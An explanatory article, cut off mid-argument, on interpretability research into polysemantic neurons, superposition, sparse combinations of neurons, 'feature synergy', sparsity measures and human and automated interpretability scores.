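# Sparse combinations of neurons as interpretable features, and feature synergy

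## Neurons, directions and mixed responses

A sparse combination of neurons is a weighted sum of the activations of a few neurons in an artificial neural network. Such a network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, and each number is the activation of one neuron. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. The simplest way is to look for whatever makes each neuron respond, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Some weighted sums respond to one recognisable thing even though the neurons in them do not. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, introduced the term *feature synergy* for cases where a weighted sum of a few neurons is easier to interpret than any of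 those neurons alone.

### The geometry of a layer

For an input x, a layer with N neurons produces a vector of N activations, f(x). This vector is a point in the layer's *activation space*, an N-dimensional space in which each neuron is one axis. A convolutional layer applies the same set of detectors, called channels, at every position in an image, and "neuron" here means one channel. Klindt and colleagues average each channel over all positions, so an image yields one number per channel.

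A *direction* u is a vector of N weights, one per neuron. Its response to an input is the dot product of the two vectors:

f(x) · u = u₁f₁(x) + u₂f₂(x) + … + u_N f_N(x)

A single neuron is a direction in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Any tool for studying neurons also works on directions.

An invented layer with two neurons, A and B, shows why anyone would bother with the others.

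| Image | Neuron A | Neuron B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Car | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Horse | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Neuron A responds equally to a cat and a car, so no threshold on A can separate them. Combining A with neuron B separates them, because A + B is highest for cats and A − B is positive only for cars. The network already encoded this distinction, but along directions that don't align with individual neurons.

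Researchers don't have such a table for a real network, so they usually run a large dataset through the network, sort the inputs by how strongly a neuron or direction responds, and look at the few at the top, called its *top examples*. Neuron A's top examples would be a mix of cats and cars, while those of A + B would all be cats. The method is easy to use and common in this literature, but it shows only the strongest responses. A direction's five top images can all show the same kind of thing even if the direction also responds moderately to many others.

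### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

In this field, a *feature* is a property of the input that researchers think a direction represents. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is *polysemantic*. A common example is a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* adds that, as far as anyone can tell, no property shared by cats and cars explains this. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reported a similar neuron. When the researchers synthesised its preferred image, they got a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. Neuroscientists call this kind of response *mixed selectivity* and have found it in the frontal lobes of macaques, among other places.

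The best-known explanation for why training would produce such neurons is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, on directions that are not all at right angles to each other. The table above is an example, with three features (cat, car and horse) in two dimensions. The drawback is that features can interfere with each other. If activations add up, a picture with both a car and a horse gives A = 3 and B = 3, the same reading as a cat. This mistake is serious if cars and horses often appear together but tolerable if they rarely do. Interference is also smaller in a space with thousands of dimensions, because it has room for far more directions that are *nearly* at right angles than it has axes.

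Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained a small network to compress a vector x of synthetic features into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and reconstruct it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where the ReLU nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero. When there were five features and two dimensions, and the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent most of the time, the network stored extra features in overlapping directions. Networks without the ReLU never did this. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that the step from these toy models to real networks is very unclear.

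Polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. If we remove the horses from the table, neuron A still responds to both cats and cars, but there are now only two features and two neurons. Neuron B gives the value of the cat feature exactly, and A − B gives the value of the car feature exactly, even for a picture that contains both. Neuron A is polysemantic here because the features are at an angle to the axes. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) likewise distinguishes a feature spread over several neurons, which a suitable linear combination can decode, from superposition, which requires more features than there are orthogonal directions.

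A neuron can also appear polysemantic because of how a network does arithmetic. A network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and a neuron that tracks x + y will respond when either quantity is large. This neuron appears polysemantic only if we treat x and y, rather than their sum, as the features.

If a layer represents no more features than it has neurons, and the features' directions are linearly independent, a single change of axes can recover all of them. In superposition, the layer represents more features than it has neurons, so no change of axes can recover them all, and a method for finding them has to look for more directions than there are neurons.

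### Why the neuron axes might be special

In a purely linear network, the neuron axes are no more meaningful than any other directions. Suppose a network computes W₂W₁x, and let O be any rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) points out that W₂O⁻¹OW₁x is the same function, because the second layer undoes the rotation applied to the first. The rotation changes the activations of the middle neurons but not the output.

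A nonlinearity applied to each coordinate separately removes this freedom. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Rotating first changes the result, so the axes the nonlinearity acts on differ from all other directions. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a *privileged basis*.

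Klindt and colleagues suggest how ReLU could make individual neurons meaningful. With two neurons, ReLU leaves a point unchanged if both values are positive and moves it to zero if both are negative. If only one value is positive, ReLU moves the point onto that neuron's axis, so that neuron alone represents the input. They guessed that neurons that are often active alone would be easier to interpret. As expected, neurons whose activity rose and fell with the rest of the layer scored lower on their automated measure of interpretability.

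Bird (2025) tested this more directly in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* by moving the nonlinearity. He trained small networks to reproduce images through a narrow middle layer, but applied the nonlinearity along directions other than the neuron axes, in one case 48 directions in a layer of 24 neurons. He then swept a cone through the activation space and counted how many activations fell inside it. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions, and he found no alignment with the neuron axes. The networks were tiny, and Bird deliberately kept other possible sources of preferred axes out of the training, but the result ties the clustering to the nonlinearity rather than to the coordinate system itself. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) goes further and treats the existence of distinct neurons as an artefact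 of the functions designers choose.

A privileged basis only makes it sensible to ask whether neurons mean something. It does not guarantee that they do.

### From the neuron doctrine to random directions

The hope that individual neurons have single meanings is older than modern neural networks. In the 1950s physiologists found cells in animals' visual systems that fired for a dot on a contrasting background, or for a line at one orientation. In 1972 Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* used such findings to propose a doctrine of perception. One of its five "dogmas" holds that the sensory system aims to represent the stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. This view makes a single cell the natural place to look for a single meaning, and early work on image networks largely adopted this approach.

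In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated individual neurons with those that most strongly activated random directions. They did this in a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, then a leading photograph classifier. By eye, the images for random directions looked just as coherent. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that there was no distinction between individual high-level units and random linear combinations of them, which would make the neuron an arbitrary choice of axis.

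That claim no longer holds, at least in its strong form. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) counted the concepts that units detect instead of judging the units by eye. They collected images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, many of them marked pixel by pixel, and called a unit a detector for a concept when the regions that activated it most strongly overlapped the labelled regions by more than a set threshold. When they applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. The rotation destroyed no information, and when they retrained the upper layers, the network reached 51.7 per cent accuracy on the rotated version and 51.9 per cent on the original.

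Zhou and colleagues also found a case that may explain the earlier result. The top images for one rotated direction looked like a highly consistent set of heads, but over the whole dataset the direction matched heads less well than a single unit did. The top images alone would not have shown this difference. Their count, however, misses units that respond to concepts not among the 1,197.

The rotation test shows that neurons are better than *typical* directions, since a random rotation mixes every unit into every new axis. It provides little evidence about directions found by deliberate search. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the native axes of 12 language models with both random and fitted rotations. They studied the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. No coordinate-wise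 nonlinearity acts there, so there is little theoretical reason to expect special axes. They matched each unit of one model to its best-correlated unit in another. The average correlation on unseen sentences was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and this small gap appeared in every pair of models. A rotation fitted for the purpose did much better than the native axes, and the same ordering held when the target was a linguistic feature such as grammatical correctness. A polysemantic neuron can therefore still be privileged, as long as it carries more information about some feature than a random direction would.

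### Learning a dictionary of directions

So the good directions need finding, and the standard way to find them without labels is *dictionary learning*. It looks for a set of directions, the dictionary, from which one can rebuild every activation vector as a weighted sum, usually with only a few directions in use for any one input. The most common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It takes the vector a = f(x), computes a wide hidden layer z = ReLU(Wa + b), often with many more units than a has coordinates, and rebuilds the vector as â = Dz + c. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, and each entry of z is the amount of that direction present in the input. Training minimises

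‖a − â‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_K|)

where K is the number of hidden units. The first term is the reconstruction error. The other, the sparsity penalty, pushes most entries of z to zero, and the number λ sets the exchange rate between the two: raise it and fewer directions are active per input, but the reconstruction gets worse. The objective never mentions meaning. That the resulting directions correspond to something a person would recognise is a bet, and researchers have to check it afterwards.

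In large language models, learned directions have often been easier to interpret than individual neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and compared random samples of 50 neurons and 50 learned directions. The neurons were significantly less interpretable and typically responded in several unrelated contexts. A learned direction also had almost nothing in common with the neuron that best matched it. The evidence against neurons is not conclusive, however. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

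Small groups of neurons lie between single neurons and learned directions. The sparsity penalty limits how many directions an input uses, but not how many neurons each direction draws on, so a learned direction may spread its weight over the entire layer. A sum of two or five neurons is nearly as easy to inspect as one, and it can represent a direction that no single neuron does. But adding neurons can blur a clear response as easily as sharpen a mixed one. The question is when a few neurons together pick out something more clearly than the best of them does alone.

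## What counts as a sparse combination

The word *sparse* has two meanings in this field. A direction is *sparse over neurons* if only a few of its weights are non-zero, which makes it a small combination of neurons. It is *sparse over inputs* if it responds to only a few of the inputs in a dataset. Neither property implies the other. For example, a single neuron that fires for every outdoor photograph has one non-zero weight, but it is active on a large share of most photo collections. A sum of 200 neurons might respond only to one rare word.

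Sparse autoencoders enforce sparsity only over inputs. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both apply the restriction to the hidden activations. Some versions replace the sparsity penalty with a limit on the number of active hidden values. TopK, listed in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), keeps only the largest hidden values for each input. If a dictionary has 10,000 directions and the limit is 50, the average direction is active on 0.5 per cent of inputs, but it can still involve every neuron in the layer.

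Requiring one kind of sparsity can work against the other. Hoyer's *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* studies a method that rebuilds each data vector as a sum of learned building blocks, using no negative numbers. The method lets the user separately set the sparsity of the blocks and of the amounts of each block used. In one experiment, the data were photographs of faces, with pixels corresponding to neurons. When Hoyer made the blocks sparse, each covered a small part of the face. When he made only the amounts sparse, the blocks spread over the whole face, because each photograph used fewer blocks and each block had to account for more of the image. This trade-off depends on the data. On patches of natural scenes, sparse amounts produced edges and lines where the standard method had produced round blobs.

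Hoyer thought the choice had to depend on the problem. A doctor looking for diseases in records of symptoms might assume that each disease is rare but causes many symptoms, and so would make the amounts sparse and leave the blocks unrestricted. Features in a neural network could also be rare but involve many neurons each.

### Measuring sparsity over neurons

The simplest rule is to allow at most k non-zero weights, for some fixed k. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule for classifiers that detect a concept in text from a handful of neurons. The rule works well as a limit on a search, but badly as a measure of directions found by some other method, because learned weights are rarely exactly zero and a weight of 0.0001 counts as much as a weight of 1. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, add that the count gives an optimiser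 no gradient. Ignoring weights below some threshold deals with the tiny weights, but the count then depends on the threshold.

An L1 penalty supplies the missing gradient. It adds λ(|u₁| + … + |u_N|) to whatever the search is minimising. This is the autoencoder's penalty, applied to the weights instead of the activations. It pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size, so weights that contribute little end up at exactly zero. According to Hurley and Rickard, in most settings the surviving weights are the ones an exact count would have selected. But halving every weight also halves the penalty, without removing any neurons. *DeepHoyer* (2019) describes the same weakness geometrically: the L1 penalty has its only minimum at the origin, where all the weights are zero, whereas a penalty based on the ratio of L1 to ordinary length has minima along the axes.

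*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) keeps the largest p per cent of a direction's weights and sets the rest to zero. The number of neurons left depends on the size of the layer. For example, 1 per cent is two or three neurons in a layer of 256, and 102 in a layer of 10,240.

For scoring a finished direction, a common choice is the index that Hoyer proposed. For a direction u over N neurons,

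H(u) = (√N − ‖u‖₁/‖u‖₂) / (√N − 1)

where ‖u‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖u‖₂ is the direction's length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The ratio of the two is 1 when a single neuron has all the weight and √N when all the weights are equal in size. H therefore runs from 0, for a perfectly even spread, to 1, for a single neuron, and rescaling the weights doesn't change it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, use H to measure how closely learned directions in image networks align with individual neurons.

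A simpler score is the cosine of the angle between the direction and its nearest neuron. This equals the largest absolute weight divided by the direction's length.

Both scores are simple to compute for a direction with k weights of 1 and zeros elsewhere. Its L1 norm is k and its L2 norm is √k, so their ratio in Hoyer's formula is √k. In a layer of 256 neurons, this gives H = (16 − √k)/15. The direction's cosine similarity with each of the k neurons is 1/√k.

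| Neurons with equal weight (k) | H in a layer of 256 | H in a layer of 10,240 | Cosine to each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.996 | 0.707 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.125 |
| 256 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.063 |

An H of 0.80 sounds very sparse, but in the smaller layer it means 16 neurons, which is a lot to look through. A combination of 64 neurons scores 0.53 in the smaller layer and 0.93 in the larger one, so values of H are hard to compare between layers of different widths.

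Hurley and Rickard checked 15 measures of sparsity against six criteria, and only the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality, met all of them. Hoyer's index fails one, *cloning*, which requires that repeating a vector end to end leave its sparsity unchanged. *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls this criterion not crucial. If someone has to inspect every neuron in a combination, a good measure should fail it, because the repeated vector has twice as many neurons to inspect. The Gini index of k equal weights among N is 1 − k/N, so 64 neurons out of 256 and 2,560 out of 10,240 both score 0.75, even though 2,560 neurons are too many for a person to inspect.

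Another doubt about H is that it arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity (*A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods*, 2026). A direction with a weight of 1 on one neuron and 0.01 on each of the other 255 has no zeros, but its H is 0.83, higher than that of a direction with 16 equal weights and 240 exact zeros. This is a fault only if the small weights matter.

The cosine has a worse limitation, because it depends only on the largest weight's share of the length. An even pair has a cosine of 0.707 to each of its neurons. So does a direction with a weight of 1 on one neuron and about 0.063 on each of the other 255, although its H is only 0.27. A cutoff near 0.7 therefore doesn't distinguish a pair from a single neuron with a long tail, and it can classify both as a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*,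 use cutoffs of 0.6 or 0.7 to decide which learned features match one neuron. They compare the neurons' input and output weights, which need not be at right angles, so the worked values are only a guide there.

All these measures also depend on the choice of axes. In a layer of two neurons, the direction (1, 0) has an H of 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same direction has two weights of equal size and an H of 0. Gurnee and colleagues search the neurons of feed-forward layers because they see no reason to expect sparsity where no nonlinearity singles out the axes. The weights must also be in comparable units. If neuron A's activations vary a hundred times as much as neuron B's, then A + B is nearly the same as A. Klindt and colleagues avoid this by standardising each neuron's activity before adding.

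### The cost of trying every combination

Scoring every combination and keeping the best works for pairs in a modest layer, but the number of combinations grows quickly with k and with the size of the layer. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 × 255 / 2 = 32,640 pairs, and Klindt and colleagues scored all of them in one layer of an image network. The same layer has 2,763,520 triples and about 175 million sets of four. The feed-forward layers of Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, have 10,240 neurons each, which makes about 52 million pairs and 179 billion triples per layer.

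If scoring one combination takes a millisecond, scoring every pair in the smaller layer takes 33 seconds, every triple 46 minutes, and every set of four neurons two days. In the larger layer, scoring every pair takes about 15 hours and every triple more than five years. These figures assume that all weights are equal and positive. Allowing negative weights multiplies the number of candidates, and allowing unequal weights makes it infinite.

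Choosing the best k neurons for a classifier is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Gurnee and colleagues can prove that they have found the best set only when k is small, and even then they first discard neurons that look unpromising individually. This step can remove neurons that are useful only in combination. Suppose neuron A responds to the presence of a cat plus the overall brightness of the image, and neuron B responds to brightness alone. B carries no information about cats by itself, so a ranking of single neurons would put it near the bottom, even though A − B detects cats perfectly.

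### Should a search insist on few neurons?

The most obvious reason to require sparsity is that people have to inspect the result. Shabalin and Piotrowski call sparsity "a necessary prior for manual inspection" and give an example from Gemma 3 4B. They trained a *transcoder*, a wider and sparser replacement that imitates a feed-forward layer, and found a feature whose top examples all contained the word "red". They then approximated the feature's output direction with four neurons. The largest weight, 0.68, went to a neuron that responds to "red" and "transparent", and the next, 0.38, to a neuron for colour words. The two smaller weights went to neurons for the letter R and for syllables such as "rid" and "rip". A person can see how these four neurons add up to "red" but couldn't do the same with 400.

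The four neurons didn't capture the whole direction, though. Their sum had a cosine of 0.85 with it, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. Squaring 0.85 gives 0.72, so 28 per cent of the direction's squared length lies outside those four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect such remainders are noise, and in some of their transcoders many features did keep part of their random starting direction. But the remainder could also be a real contribution from hundreds of neurons with tiny weights.

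Sparse combinations are also easier to trace to the network's weights. A feed-forward layer's output is the sum of its neurons' output weight vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. As Shafran and colleagues point out, any combination of neurons therefore has an exact counterpart in the output, which is the same weighted sum of their output vectors. This is equally true for 10,000 neurons, but a sparse combination has fewer terms to check. Sparsity helps more on the input side. Each neuron applies its own nonlinearity, so a sum of neurons generally has no single input direction, and someone has to examine the neurons one by one.

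Another argument for small combinations is that they have less room to fit noise. Given 5,000 labelled sentences, a classifier that can use all 10,240 neurons will almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random, while a classifier with two neurons can't. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the low capacity of sparse classifiers keeps them from memorising accidental correlations. But searching for the best neurons also creates a chance to fit noise. Twenty examples can be labelled in only about a million ways, and there are 52 million pairs of neurons, so some pair may well fit a random labelling. The chosen combination therefore has to be tested on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

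None of these arguments shows that networks actually represent features with few neurons. Klindt and colleagues do give a reason to expect this, citing the principle that brains minimise wiring length. But that principle does not obviously apply to an ordinary artificial layer, because the next layer multiplies the entire activation vector by a weight matrix, so summing hundreds of neurons takes no more computation than summing two. Shabalin and Piotrowski themselves think that features not aligned with a single neuron probably consist of many neurons firing together, and they admit they have no way to understand sums of dozens or hundreds.

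According to Gurnee and colleagues' summary of toy models of superposition, the most common and important features get their own neurons, while rarer or less important features are spread across more neurons. If large networks do the same, a search restricted to a few neurons will miss rare features more often than common ones, so the features it finds will be a biased sample of what the layer represents.

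Shabalin and Piotrowski tried to build the restriction into training by adding a term that pulled each transcoder feature towards a combination of its four most similar neurons. With this term, the transcoder failed to reconstruct 21.3 per cent of the variance in the layer's output, up from 19.5 per cent. The small increase is weak evidence that diffuse sums are not essential, because the term encouraged sparse combinations without requiring them and may mostly have moved features towards their single nearest neuron.

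Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a method with no preference for few neurons can produce sparse structure. They took inputs that activate a given neuron and grouped them with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. A language model then tried to match each group to the four other neurons most closely associated with it. It was right in 76 per cent of trials, compared with 66 per cent for the features trained towards sparse combinations. They call this result surprising and say it needs more scrutiny. If it holds up, researchers could search without limiting the number of neurons and measure the sparsity of what they find afterwards.

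Any limit on the number of neurons, k, is best understood as a restriction on the search. Finding two neurons that jointly detect cats is informative whatever the rest of the layer does, but failing to find them is weak evidence that the layer doesn't represent cats. One check is to raise k, as Gurnee and colleagues do, and see how much accuracy on new examples improves. A large improvement means the smaller combination left out useful information. This check needs labelled examples of the concept, so it can't help when nobody knows in advance what a direction represents.

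## What counts as more interpretable

Without labelled examples, researchers need a score that depends only on which inputs a direction responds to. Most such scores are based on the idea that a person who understands what makes a direction respond should be able to predict its response to a new input.

### The matching task

Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, turned this idea into an experiment. In the standard version, a participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, along with two new images. One of the new images activates the unit strongly and the other weakly, and the participant has to pick the strong one. The researchers mainly wanted to test synthetic images, which an algorithm builds to maximise a unit's activation. With these as references,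 participants chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They did better with ordinary photographs, and answered faster and more confidently.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the task on 767 units from nine image networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. A unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers. With photographs as references, the networks averaged about 80 per cent, and none beat GoogLeNet, a design then almost a decade old. Larger networks, larger training sets and better classification didn't make units more interpretable.

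The score for a single unit is much noisier than these averages. Thirty people judged each unit, so if a unit's true accuracy is 80 per cent, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. In a pilot with 80 neurons from the image network DINOv2, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that judging more neurons improves the estimate for a whole network faster than judging each one more carefully. A random 30 of the neurons gave an average that varied by only 0.014 around the score for all 80. This finding doesn't apply to feature synergy, which compares one particular combination with its own members, so only more answers about each of them can make the comparison more precise.

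A participant can also answer correctly without understanding the unit. Colin and colleagues noticed that the strong and weak reference images often show different kinds of things. In one trial, it was easier to tell that the unit had nothing to do with monkeys than to see what it did respond to. They therefore repeated the experiment with weak images from the same categories as the strong ones. Average accuracy for neurons in ResNet50, a widely used image network, was 78.8 per cent without this control and 76.2 per cent with it. The gap is small, but Colin and colleagues think the control only partly solved the problem.

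A unit can also score highly on the task while responding to two unrelated things. Suppose its nine strong reference images show five cats and four car fronts. If the strong query image is a cat, the participant can match it to the cats and ignore the cars. A high score shows that examples are enough to predict the unit's strong responses, but not that those responses have a single meaning.

### An index that needs no participants

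Searching for combinations with this task would be expensive. Scoring all 32,640 pairs in a layer of 256 neurons, with 30 answers per pair, would require 979,200 answers. Colin and colleagues paid participants $2.75 for a session of about 40 trials. At that rate, scoring every pair would cost about $67,000, and scoring every triple would cost about $5.7 million.

Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants with a formula. Their *interpretability index* takes the M images in a dataset to which a direction u responds most strongly, with M = 5, and averages how similar they are to each other:

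II(u) = (1/M) Σⱼ Σₖ sim(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here j and k each run from 1 to M. The double sum has M² terms, so an average would divide by M². The formula as printed gives M times that average, which doesn't affect rankings as long as M stays fixed. The sum also compares each image with itself, which adds the same amount to every score. The table uses a similarity of 1 for two images of the same class and 0 otherwise.

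| Top five images | Matching pairs (of 10) | Index as printed | Divided by M² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cats | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Four cats, one car | 6 | 3.4 | 0.68 |
| Three cats, two cars | 4 | 2.6 | 0.52 |
| Five different classes | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Klindt and colleagues tried three similarity measures, of which class labels are the most abstract. Class labels miss features that several classes share. For example, a direction for wheels would pick out images of both cars and trucks, so it would get only a middling score. Average colour, the least abstract measure, compares the mean red, green and blue values of two images. Images of five unrelated objects, each against a blue sky, would score well on it.

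LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) falls between these two. It passes both images through a network already trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet, and measures how far apart their activations are at several layers. It then combines these distances using learned weights. Klindt and colleagues use LPIPS for most of their analysis. They reverse the sign of the distance, so a higher score still means more interpretable. The scores are small negative numbers in arbitrary units.

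To check that LPIPS tracks human judgement, Klindt and colleagues built a simulated participant and gave it the trials that people had completed in Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's study. For each of the two query images, the simulated participant finds the most similar of the nine strong reference images, and it picks the query with the closer match. They measured its agreement with people by the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The highest AUC was 0.71, in the early layers of ResNet50. Agreement was poorer in later layers, so they confined most of their remaining analysis of image networks to an early layer.

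This is modest support for the index. 0.71 is well short of 1, and the human data covered single neurons in a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Klindt and colleagues used the index to score combinations of neurons in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. The simulated participant uses the best match among the reference images, so a direction that responds to both cats and cars can pass, as it can with people. The index gives the same direction a low score because it averages over all pairs. Klindt and colleagues preferred the index partly because the simulated participant's accuracy was often near its maximum and so couldn't separate good directions from very good ones. But the two measures differ most on mixed directions, which are the ones that matter here.

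Any score built from pairs of images also ignores context, because a fixed measure of similarity gives each pair the same value whatever else is in the set. People instead infer the topic from all the examples together. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the words *apple*, *orange* and *android*. The odd one out is *android* if the topic is fruit, but *orange* if it is operating systems. Five photographs that share only a striped object somewhere in the frame could therefore score as dissimilar under LPIPS, even though a person would soon spot the stripes.

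A later method, from Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), follows the human task more closely. It also computes perceptual similarities between the query and reference images, but feeds them into a classifier that predicts the correct query. The resulting scores correlate well with the human scores. According to the Brendel Group's companion page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, they also reproduce the human ranking of networks. The method made it possible to score more than 70 million units from 835 networks. In Colin and colleagues' summary, most networks have many interpretable units and differ mainly in how many very uninterpretable ones they have.

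Small differences in the automated score are not very reliable, though. VGG16, another image network, scored 89.3 per cent and ResNet50 scored 87.4 per cent, but Colin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two networks' neurons when they tested human participants.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automatic measures of how clear and how polysemantic a unit's examples look to people. In tests, the measures often did better than human participants. This is possible only if the correct answer comes from something other than human opinion, such as the unit's actual activations. A high score then shows that the examples contain enough information to predict the unit, but a person may still not see the pattern in them.

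### Descriptions and sorting tests for text

In language models, the top examples are passages of text in which a neuron responds strongly. Usually, another language model writes a short description of what these passages have in common. A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict the neuron's responses to new text.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) covers three versions of this test. In *simulation*, the judge rates how well each token (a word or part of a word) fits the description, for example from 0 to 9, and researchers compare the ratings with the real activations. In *detection*, the judge decides which whole passages should activate the neuron. In *fuzzing*, the judge gets passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. The concept detection score that Shafran and colleagues use for groups of neurons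 is a related measure.

A low score on these tests may mean that the neuron is mixed, that the description is poor, or that the judge applied the description badly. A high score isn't evidence that a neuron has a single meaning unless someone reads the description, because "cat faces or the fronts of cars" could predict a polysemantic neuron's activity almost perfectly. The test data may also contain structural shortcuts. If active passages were usually longer than inactive ones, for instance, a judge could do well while ignoring the description.

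Sorting tests don't use descriptions. In the *word intrusion task*, a person sees several words that score highly on one dimension of a model, plus one that doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. The intruder in *one, two, three, elephant*, for example, is easy to find. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues describe an early success from 2012, when Murphy and colleagues compared two ways of representing words as numbers. People found the intruder 46 per cent of the time with a standard matrix factorisation and 92 per cent of the time with a sparse, non-negative representation.

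But word intrusion only tests whether the top words belong together. A dimension that responds to *one*, *two* and *three* would pass even if it responded to no other numbers. In the related *topic intrusion task*, judges start from an input and decide which units should be active for it, which can reveal such gaps.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used a newer sorting test, the *sort eval*, to compare neurons with transcoder features in Gemma 3 4B. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, receives ten passages that activate unit A, ten that activate unit B, and one more that activates one of the two, and has to decide which. In one version of the test, the ten passages for each unit were those that activated it most strongly. In the other, they sorted all the stored passages for a unit by activation, divided them into ten equal groups and drew one from each.

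### Clear at the top, mixed below

Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the passages that activated them most strongly, so these top examples alone gave little reason to look beyond single neurons. When the passages came from across the activation range, neurons were clearly less accurate than transcoder features.

The table at the start shows how this can happen. The direction A + B gives 6 for a cat and 3 for a car or a horse. In a dataset of 100 cats, 1,000 cars and 1,000 horses, its 100 strongest responses are all to cats, so any score based on its top examples will be excellent. Yet fewer than 5 per cent of the images that activate it are cats. Whether A + B is a cat detector depends on how the next layer uses it. A later neuron that fires only above 4 would respond only to cats, whereas one that uses the whole range would also respond to cars and horses.

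People averaged about 80 per cent in the matching task when the query images were those that activated a unit most and least in the whole dataset. Their performance dropped sharply when Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel chose less extreme queries. Klindt and colleagues saw the simulated participant's accuracy fall in the same way, both for single neurons and for combinations of them.

Each configuration in the sort eval had 500 trials, which gives a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points, so a small gap at the top of the range would be hard to detect. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't check the judge against people. They counted a neuron as active only when it was among the most active in its layer, so their broad sample leaves out the weakest responses. They also treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

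The sort eval also tolerates some mixing, for the same reason as the matching task. If A's passages are half about cats and half about cars, and B's are all about dates, a new passage about a cat clearly belongs with A. The neurons' good results at the top of the range therefore don't show that each has one meaning there. Shabalin and Piotrowski plotted the strongest activations of neuron 5039, the one behind the "red" feature in their example, and found distinct clusters for "red", "transparent", "display", "visibility" and "redirect", among others.

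### Are true features the most interpretable directions?

Researchers also use interpretability scores to decide whether they have found the features a network really represents, which is a much stronger conclusion than that a direction is easy to read. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues set out an argument for it. Suppose the inputs arise from a set of underlying features, such as the presence of an elephant, and let I be a score from 0 to 1 for how interpretable a direction is. The argument then runs as follows:

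1. Every true feature has I = 1, and a weighted sum of two different features has I < 1.
2. The activations of neurons are weighted sums of true features.
3. So neurons are on average less interpretable than the features, and undoing the mixture raises the average to its maximum.

(In the first premise both weights must be non-zero, since otherwise the "sum" is just one of the features.)

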